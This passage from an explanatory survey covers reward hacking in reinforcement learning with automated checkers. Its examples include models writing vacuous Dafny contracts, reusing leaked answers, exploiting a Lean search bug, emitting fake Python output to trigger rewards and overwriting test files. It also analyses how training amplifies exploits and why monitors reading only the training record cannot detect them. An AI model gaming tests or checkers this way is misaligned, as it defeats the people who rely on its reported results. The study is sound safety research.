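In another task, the result had to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), and the file already defined that function as ab − a − b + 1. The model could earn the full reward by calling the function and returning its value. Whether this is an exploit depends on what the author wanted. The program gives the right number for every input, so it would satisfy someone who only needed working code. But Tan wanted the model to work out the algorithm, and the answer was already in the file.

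Partial credit led to a third pattern, in which the model settled on templates that compiled but failed verification. A strictly binary reward would have given these templates zero. Because of partial credit, the 58.1 percent figure is an average reward, not the share of programs that Dafny verified. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the increase came from each pattern, or how much was real progress.

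Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract expressed the exercise, and for how much of the answer it leaked. This time the tasks came from a full benchmark that included the APPS tasks. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, but only 196 of the 677 from APPS. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.3 percent to 24.7 percent, then fell to 9.7 percent by the end. Because the new run also used tasks from other sources and a different output format, the drop from 58.1 percent doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from exploits.

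Removing easy tasks also makes learning harder. Tan's training method compares several answers to the same task and learns little from a task if they all earn the same reward. With a binary reward, if each of eight answers succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that their rewards differ is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99 percent for p = 0.5 but only 8 percent for p = 0.01. Weak contracts therefore gave the model frequent rewards, while the better contracts often gave it nothing to learn from.

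In another experiment, the model could make up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. At the end of training, 31.1 percent of held-out tasks were verified within four attempts, compared with 9.7 percent in the earlier experiment. But the new experiment also used a model with 30 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, different training software and a different reward, so Tan does not attribute the gain to the error messages alone. The gap is smaller between the best checkpoints, at 32.5 percent compared with 24.7 percent. The error messages also rarely led to a successful repair, as 87 of the 90 verified solutions in the held-out logs had succeeded on the first attempt.

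### Contracts that permit everything

A model can also be given a finished program and asked to write its contract. If the reward is 1 whenever Dafny verifies the program against the contract, the model can get it by writing "ensures true", which every program satisfies, or "requires false", which makes the contract hold vacuously because it applies to no input.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on this task with partial rewards. A model earns 0.05 for producing readable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. Without further rules, a trivial contract such as "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. *SpecRL* therefore gives a reward of 0 if the contract is trivial, or if the model changes the program or inserts an "assume" statement, which makes Dafny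 accept a claim without proof.

This penalty doesn't catch contracts that are weak without being trivial. For these, Huang and colleagues run the original program on chosen inputs and replace each output with a wrong one. The share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects determines the last 0.50 of the reward. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and −1 for an empty list. The four wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the first list, and 99 for the empty one. One contract covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so it earns 0.625 in total. Adding the requirement that the result be in the list also rules out 14 and 100, which raises the reward to 0.875. The contract must also cover the empty list to earn the full reward.

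On 232 programs that the models had not trained on, the 7-billion-parameter model's contracts rejected 24.3 percent of the wrong outputs, up from 18.2 percent before reinforcement learning. The share of its answers that Dafny verified nearly doubled to 10.4 percent. In tests on a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs led to weaker contracts. When the reward for verification was removed instead, the contracts rejected more wrong outputs than ever, but fewer of them verified than before reinforcement learning. A contract that rejects every output, right or wrong, would score perfectly on rejecting wrong ones.

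Huang and colleagues also compared SpecRL with a yes-or-no reward for writing a contract at least as strong as the dataset's. A weak contract can earn this reward if the dataset's contract is also weak. In one example, a method searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The dataset's contract required only that such an item exist whenever the method returns "true", so a method that always returned "false" would satisfy it. That contract rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained on the yes-or-no reward got full marks for a contract that rejected 5, while the model trained with SpecRL wrote one that rejected all 8.

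However, an output counts as wrong only if it differs from the program's. If the program has a bug, a contract that exactly describes the buggy behavior gets the highest reward.

### Theorems that are easier than the problem

Mathematical statements can be too weak in the same way. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) give the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If an AI system instead writes the Lean statement with the hypotheses a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, Lean will accept a correct proof, but the theorem won't cover cases such as a = ½. Mickus and Petkevičius also audited a project seeking faster ways to multiply large integers. Its website listed five of ten goals as "Proved", but only three of the five proofs established the full claim. The other two covered only particular numbers or finite tables.

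Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. A Lean function returns a value for every input of its type, even where mathematicians leave the result undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of a negative number. Subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A statement that doesn't exclude such inputs may be false because of them, or true for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

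Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such defects in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Their programs scanned 13 versions of these collections, with 10,318 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings. The main types were:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may be cut off at 0 | 796 |
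| Functions such as square roots or logarithms outside their usual domain | 540 |
| Integer division | 538 |
| Axioms or missing proofs | 199 |
| Theorems with a concrete counterexample | 79 |

Most of these findings are warnings, and some are false alarms. The programs mechanically confirmed 398 of the findings, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that no object could meet the theorem's hypotheses. More than half of the confirmed defects came from one collection, ProverBench, which accounts for all 199 findings in the "axioms" row. The counts include several versions of the same problems, so dividing them by the number of problems would not give an error rate.

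The defects can raise or lower test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI systems on 20 problems whose flawed statements were impossible to prove, and neither system solved any. After the statements were corrected, one system solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than the original problem raise scores, and only these create exploits. When the researchers replaced one collection with a version in which people had repaired such statements, the systems' scores fell.

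A weak statement can also make an open problem look solved. Without human help, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of Problem 124, one of many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than what Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Whether the Lean statement was unfaithful depends partly on whether it is compared with the problem's printed wording or with the intended question. These can differ because mathematicians sometimes omit conditions on paper too. The kernel accepts a valid proof of the formal statement whether or not that statement matches either one.

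### Replacing the goal to find contradictions

A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe such a case from their project to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The original passage lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral that have positive real and imaginary parts, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version listed them by increasing real part instead.

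No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part and should have come before it. The Lean theorem assumed that the list existed, so its hypotheses were contradictory and any conclusion would have followed from them. The proof compiled without errors, and every language-model judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the translation as faithful.

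Their vacuity check did catch it. The check replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with a meaningless placeholder and runs Lean on the same proof again. A proof that really establishes the conclusion should now fail, because the hypotheses don't imply the placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. Engineers detect vacuity in temporal formulas similarly, by replacing part of the formula and checking again.

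This check needs a finished proof, and it can't detect that a theorem is too weak if its hypotheses are consistent. It would probably also miss contradictory hypotheses when the proof rearranges the original conclusion before using the contradiction, because the rearranging step would fail on the placeholder.

Mei and Douglas therefore combine it with language-model judges and a numerical check that evaluates formulas at sample points. This check can also find errors in the source. In one case, a faithful translation reproduced a false inequality from the source. All the other methods accepted it, but the numerical check found a counterexample.

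The following table compares the combined method with a single GPT-5.5 judge on three sets of statements that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The error rate is the share of accepted statements that were labelled incorrect, which corresponds to the hacked share of a policy.

| Set of statements | Errors among accepted: combined | Errors among accepted: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements rejected: combined | Correct statements rejected: GPT-5.5 |
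|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas's own project | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method accepts fewer errors but also rejects more correct statements, although some statements labelled correct turned out to have defects. The placeholder test did not affect the results on Beyond Compilation and ProofNet because it requires finished proofs, and these sets had none.

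### A trivial step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A trivial condition in the middle of a proof is different from one in the statement being proved. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The proof consists of 175,187 machine-written files and has no accompanying paper. Nielsen, a critic, soon pointed out that one of its conditions, meant to express a geometric property, was defined as "True" and therefore held for everything. Nielsen concluded that the whole proof was empty.

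*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) shows why this doesn't follow. The Fresnel theorem was vacuous because its hypotheses could never all hold. A trivially true condition inside a proof doesn't weaken the conclusion, because when H always holds, "if H, then P" is equivalent to P. Alpöge's final theorem has no hypotheses, so it cannot be vacuous.

Schiller also compiled all the files, which took 52 hours, and traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the final theorem depends on. The trivial condition was among them, as Nielsen had said. The proof establishes the condition once and passes it to later steps, but Schiller found none that uses any information from it.

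So the final statement must match the intended claim, which is easy to check here. Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described well before the proof appeared. Mathlib's version is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean. Mickus and Petkevičius apply the same principle in their audits. Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, they compare only the final statement and the definitions it uses with the intended claim, however strange the intermediate steps look.

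Schiller cites a joint statement by the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean, which reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched a separate copy of the statement and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Nielsen's observation still matters for understanding the result, because the names in the files suggest a geometric argument that this condition doesn't supply. Schiller did not find out which part of the proof contains the main mathematical argument.

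### Proofs that never reach the kernel

Schiller also searched the files for commands that could bypass the kernel and found no sign that any had done so. Lean has several such commands. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will accept the theorem provisionally with a warning. A user can also declare any statement to be an axiom. If a collection of problems states a theorem as an axiom, an AI system can "prove" the theorem by citing it. Another command, "native_decide", settles a question by running compiled code, so the result depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as on the kernel.

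In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in the search command "apply?" could make Lean report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel's check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that at least three of the proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, depended on this bug. They conclude that systems trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The three proofs don't establish this, because they don't show whether training made the system more likely to use the bug.

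*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of strings, not in the kernel. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

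Errors in the kernel are the most serious kind. An unfaithful statement affects one task, but a kernel that accepts a proof of a contradiction will accept a proof of any statement, true or false.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's release notes (2026) confirm that the bug allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem, and that it also got past Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

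*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the developers' postmortem, which explains the cause. When the kernel processed certain data types, it built a simplified version of each type without any parameter that the type never used. It never checked what was in that parameter, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. Lean normally checks such expressions before they reach the kernel, so the exploit required a program that sent its definitions to the kernel directly. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

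The usual protection against such bugs is a second, independently written checker, because the two are unlikely to share a mistake. Nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, did check the parameter that the kernel had skipped. But a version of nanoda from a week earlier still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The skipped parameter contained, by design, an expression that the old nanoda wrongly treated as valid. The nanoda bug had already been reported and fixed, so running the latest versions of both checkers would have caught the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

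Other kernel bugs became known around the same time. Lean's notes (2026) for a July 22 release describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed proofs of false statements, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect Comparator. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list several kernel fixes and warn that some of the bugs could get past Comparator unless users also ran an independent checker such as nanoda. The exploit behind the Collatz disproof is now in a public set of tests for proof checkers, as Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

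## What training does with accepted errors

Most real checkers accept some wrong responses, but the harm depends on how often the trained policy produces them. In some experiments, exploits nearly vanished during training even though the checker rewarded them, while in others they replaced almost every correct answer.

### Training as a filter

Suppose that, before any reward training, a language model answers a particular prompt correctly with probability 0.15, produces an exploit with probability 0.05, and fails the check the rest of the time. Its hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits, is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent.

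Designers often penalise a policy for moving away from this base policy. Write π₀(y) for the base policy's probability of giving response y, and π(y) for the trained policy's. The objective is then

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

The last factor, the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that were rare before training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

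At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response, where r(y) is the reward. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a binary reward, exp(r/β) takes only two values, exp(1/β) for accepted responses and 1 for rejected ones. For β = 0.5 the first value is exp(2), about 7.39:

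| Response | Base probability | Multiplied by exp(r/β) | Divided by the total, 2.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Exploit | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Rejected | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Exploits have become more than three times as common, but correct answers have grown by the same factor, so the hacked share is still 25 percent. As the penalty weakens, the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and a failure approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so exploits can become at most five times as common as before. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the base policy's pass rate. If the base policy passes a prompt only 1 percent of the time, exploits can become up to 100 times as common.

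In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe this kind of training as a filter that changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their probabilities relative to one another. They use this known result as a baseline for measuring what real training does.

The overall hacked share can still change when the share for each prompt stays the same. Suppose the checker accepts 80 percent of responses to an easy prompt, and 5 percent of those accepted are exploits. For a hard prompt, it accepts 10 percent, and 50 percent of those accepted are exploits. In 100 attempts at each, the checker accepts 90 responses, of which 9 are exploits. If a filter raises both pass rates to 100 percent and leaves each prompt's hacked share unchanged, 200 responses are accepted, of which 55 are exploits. The overall hacked share rises from 10 to 27.5 percent. To avoid mistaking this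 for a real shift towards exploits, Li and colleagues calculate the hacked share for each prompt and then average.

### The more probable response pulls ahead

Training algorithms usually change the policy in small steps rather than jumping to this optimum. They sample responses, adjust the policy's parameters to make the rewarded ones more probable, and repeat, often with little or no KL penalty. A response the policy already samples frequently therefore receives more reinforcement than a rare one, even if both earn a reward of 1.

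The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable score for each response, where each probability is proportional to the exponential of the score. Let V be the current pass rate. Small steps that increase the expected reward raise the score of an accepted response y at the rate π(y)(1 − V). The logarithm of the ratio between the correct answer's probability and the exploit's therefore changes at the rate

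(π(correct) − π(exploit)) × (1 − V).

When a checker accepts both a correct answer and an exploit, training increases the more probable one's share of passing outputs. If the correct answer starts with probability 0.15 and the exploit with 0.05, the exploit's share falls from 25 percent to about 5 percent by the time the pass rate reaches 95 percent. Swapping the starting probabilities, with the same checker and initial pass rate, makes the exploit's share rise from 75 to about 95 percent.

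*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the model, if several ways of solving a problem are correct, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. Because GRPO's rewards depend only on the checker's verdicts, training should treat an exploit that always passes as another correct solution.

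### One wrong answer on many prompts

A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing a response to one prompt can make that response more or less likely on others. A model with separate scores for each prompt leaves out this effect.

Suppose some prompts accept a particular wrong answer and others reject it. Each time the policy gives that answer where the checker accepts it, its reward is 1 − V above the average, and training pushes the answer up by that amount. Where the checker rejects it, its reward is V below the average, and training pushes it down. If the policy gives the answer equally often on all prompts, and updates carry over equally between them, the net push is proportional to

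u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V,

where u is the fraction of prompts that accept the answer. With u = 0.3, training promotes the answer while the pass rate is 20 percent and suppresses it once the pass rate has reached 60 percent. Only an answer that every prompt accepts never meets this resistance. Li and colleagues stress that the formula describes one of several influences, so it indicates a direction and can't predict the final hacked share.

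The experiment used 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9. The policy was a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with about 100,000 parameters. It could give only 100 answers, the strings from "00" to "99", which is few enough to calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one of the 99 wrong ones. In one condition all 64 problems shared one accepted wrong answer, in another each problem had its own, and other conditions lay in between. The checker's error rate was the same in every condition.

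Before reward training, the policy's accuracy was 44 percent and its hacked share averaged about 13 percent. With separate wrong answers, training reduced the hacked share to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy to 97.4 percent. With one shared answer, the hacked share averaged 16 percent and accuracy was 84 percent. The ten runs in that condition ended with hacked shares between 2 and 56 percent, and half finished below the starting value.

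The increase was much clearer in other training set-ups. The table shows the change in the hacked share, in percentage points:

| Training set-up | Separate wrong answers | One shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, small steps | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, steps three times as large | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem | −10.3 | +66.3 |

With even larger steps, training also promoted the separate wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed. The suppression in the middle column therefore depends on the step size. Hacked shares were still higher for widely shared answers in every set-up where training converged.

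To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The copies started with identical parameters, but an update to one could not affect another. With separate copies, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference. Even when all 64 shared one, the hacked share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9 percent.

The fraction u was also a poor summary on its own. In the main experiment, the initial policy gave each wrong answer mostly on the problems that accepted it. When a quarter of the problems accepted the same wrong answer, those problems accounted for 68 percent of its total probability, so training on the others could do little to reduce it. In a further experiment, the initial policy gave one wrong answer about equally often on all problems, and only the checker varied. Training then suppressed that answer unless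 every problem accepted it. An error is therefore most likely to spread if the policy already makes it mainly on problems where the checker accepts it.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the filter result, which can help or hurt. With separate wrong answers, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the hacked share at its initial value instead of letting it fall, and accuracy dropped from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

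Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a checker that accepted two wrong answers for each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Removing either the shared answer or the problem-specific ones eliminates 64 errors, one per problem. After training, accuracy was 98.7 percent with the shared answer removed and 90.9 percent with the problem-specific answers removed. With larger steps, the difference grew to 38 points. The checker's average reward was at least 97.3 percent in every case, so monitoring it would not have shown which repair was worse.

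All these wrong answers were the same two-digit string, which the researchers had put into the policy's earlier training. In a large language model, an exploit shared across prompts is more likely to be a general habit, such as listing labels or writing to a test file. Nobody has yet measured how far such habits carry over between prompts.

### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition, which covers any policy that changes smoothly with its parameters. They divide all responses into correct ones (G), exploits (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Write q for the hacked share. Under idealised training with exact gradients and very small steps, q grows if and only if

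(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The dot product in the first term is positive if its two directions broadly agree and negative if they oppose each other. A training step shifts the balance from correct answers towards exploits whenever it has a positive component along s_H − s_G. The step is proportional to (s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G), so requiring its dot product with s_H − s_G to be positive gives the condition.

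Moya and colleagues call the first term "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive if the change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also makes exploits more likely than correct answers. For example, a model that learns to read the example tests in a programming task more closely will write more correct programs, but it may become even better at writing lookup tables that contain the examples. The term can also be negative, in which case learning to solve the task makes exploits less common.

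The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Exploits contribute to each training step in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so if the directions stay the same, a larger share is pushed up more strongly. In the policy with one score per response, the first term equals −1 and the second equals 2q. The hacked share therefore grows exactly when it is above one half, as in the earlier example.

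Correct answers can become more common even as the hacked share grows, because the pass rate grows too. In a small simulation where the checker initially accepted two-thirds of responses, correct answers became more common throughout when the initial hacked share was 10 percent. At 30 percent they first increased and then declined, and at 50 percent they declined from the start. The average reward rose in all three cases.

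### Why the training record cannot reveal exploits

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can be guaranteed to find exploits from the training record alone, even a complete record of every prompt, response, reward and parameter update.

Two worlds could have the same initial policy, checker and sequence of random numbers, but differ in whether the responses the checker accepts are all correct, as in the first world, or include some exploits, as in the second. Training begins with the same prompt in both, so the response, the checker's verdict and the resulting update are also the same. Every later step then starts from identical policies too, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the exploits in the second.

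Knowing that exploits exist doesn't solve the problem either. In a third world, the second world's correct responses are exploits and its exploits are correct, but the record is still the same. Any correction based on the record that makes exploits rarer in the second world makes correct responses rarer in the third, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer exploits while preserving correct responses.

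The proof assumes that any division of the accepted responses into correct and incorrect ones is possible. Somebody who knows what the task requires can rule out most of these divisions, but that knowledge can't come from the checker's verdicts. A programmer who reads a lookup table of primes can recognise it as an exploit without a second checker, and the renaming test for logical rules works because a good rule shouldn't depend on what the trains are called.

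### Correcting training with some true labels

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether accepted responses are correct. The simplest way to use the results is to also train the model against the exploits that the audits uncover. This can make correct answers rarer along with the exploits, because both depend on the same parameters. In one of their simulations, both became rarer at first.

The improved version removes the part of this correction that would change the overall pass rate. If no correct answer fails the check, the pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of correct answers and exploits. Because the correction doesn't change that sum, any probability it takes from exploits must go to correct answers. Exploits are guaranteed to decline only if the audits cover every exploit the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressure from the reward.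 Partial audits can also work if suppressing the known exploits tends to suppress the others.

The researchers tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint was an exploit. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, so that it could produce all three.

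After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The share of correct responses was 97.2 percent with audits of every accepted response and 95.2 percent with audits of a random quarter of them.

Two features of this experiment probably made the problem easier than it would be in practice. Exploits were common from the start and mostly relied on the same trick, so a sample of them was informative about the rest. The labels were also free and always right, whereas paying people to judge a quarter of all accepted responses would be expensive in a long training run.

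### Random errors

Whether a policy can exploit a checker's errors depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. A random error is equally likely on any wrong response, or on any correct one. The usual measure of such a checker is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

where the first rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong response and the second is the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct response earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate, so J is the difference between them. The parcel-tag reader that missed 10 percent of successes and accepted 5 percent of failures has J = 0.85, which is why its expected reward rose by 0.85 times the true success rate.

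Rad and colleagues show that under their model of GRPO, the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, correct answers eventually take over, though more slowly when J is small. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and flipping some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems before training. Its accuracy after about 1,400 steps was:

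| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The boundary is where the theory predicts. In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives appear to do more damage than false negatives, even when no policy can exploit them. The runs were too short to show whether models with noisy rewards would catch up with more training, as the theory predicts. With a KL penalty, they would be unlikely to catch up, because the policy settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J.

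### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that follow a rule. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models began with about 20 percent of their answers correct. The researchers started from a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time, so they could compare the reward with true accuracy throughout. Accuracy on new problems after training was:

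| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

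The random errors did limited harm, although OLMo's accuracy dropped to about 80 percent when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting a common format did almost no harm, because the models learned to use another. Even a checker that rejected everything in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

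Systematic false positives were far more damaging. When the checker accepted approximate answers, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50. GRPO trains on differences between rewards, so the model had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. Models learned to open with it and then usually worked through the problem properly.

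The word "python" was disastrous because the models learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and the checker rewarded this every time. J could not have predicted the collapse. It was close to 1 before training because the word was rare, and it never fell below zero because the checker still accepted every correct answer.

To find out when a trigger causes collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were more accurate than average. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of responses, and these were less accurate than average. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2 percent. Responses containing "Let me verify" were also less accurate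 than average, but the phrase appeared in only 5.9 percent of responses. The model never learned to exploit it and reached 89 percent accuracy. Phrases that appeared in more accurate responses, such as "to the result", mostly led to plateaus.

The initial policy therefore matters as much as the checker. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task, so it learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Models can also end up less accurate when the checker makes fewer errors, as happened when it accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, instead of accepting both.

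How reliably an error is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and accuracy came close to that of clean training. This was not obvious in advance, because at the start an average attempt earned a reward only 20 percent of the time. When "python" earned a reward 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

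Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so at one step in ten prevented most of the loss from the errors that had caused plateaus. With "python", the models still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with a correct answer. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and so provided no training signal, which left only the perfect checker's verdicts to influence accuracy.

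### Why some studies find noise harmless and others find collapse

Published results on checker errors seem to contradict each other. Lv and colleagues found that a model trained with rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent for clean rewards. Yet a judge that accepted empty openings such as "Thought process:" ruined a training run. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that whether the policy can trigger the error explains most of the disagreement.

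Lv's flipped rewards gave the policy nothing to exploit, because no way of answering made a flip more likely, whereas the empty openings worked on many questions. Gupta and Joshi also identify errors that follow a pattern but are tied to particular prompts, such as wrong reference answers. A policy can't make these appear elsewhere, and they tend to lower accuracy gradually. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when they replaced 10 percent of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all.

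Parameter sharing may explain another apparent conflict. In Zhang's comparison, leaky software tests inflated the training reward without harming accuracy, whereas models in the Countdown-Code experiments learned to overwrite the tests and collapsed. Li and colleagues suggest that leaks in a test suite differ from task to task, while overwriting the tests works on every task. They have not tested this hypothesis on those models.

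Some results don't fully match the theory. In Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the questions had flipped rewards. This corresponds to J = 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Other researchers flipped individual verdicts at random and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this to the training set-up, which used a fixed number of steps and a KL penalty but left out a commonly used limit on the size of updates.

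Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which had nothing to do with its answers, raised its score on a popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. J is zero for a random reward, so the theory predicts no improvement. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. Another possible cause is the limit on update size, which can strengthen habits the model already has. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

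Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the evidence that training tolerates random errors comes largely from one family of models.

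## How often AI agents exploit pass-or-fail tasks, and how the behaviour spreads

An AI agent that writes software often works in the same files as the tests that determine its reward. This gives it two ways to get a reward of 1 without doing the task. It can exploit a loophole in the tests, for example by listing the answers to the tested inputs, or it can alter the check by changing a test file or interfering with the program that reports the results. Better tests help only against loopholes, because the agent may still be able to alter the check.

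Normally somebody has to read an agent's work to tell whether it passed honestly. Two benchmarks avoid this by using tasks in which a program can recognise an exploit.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

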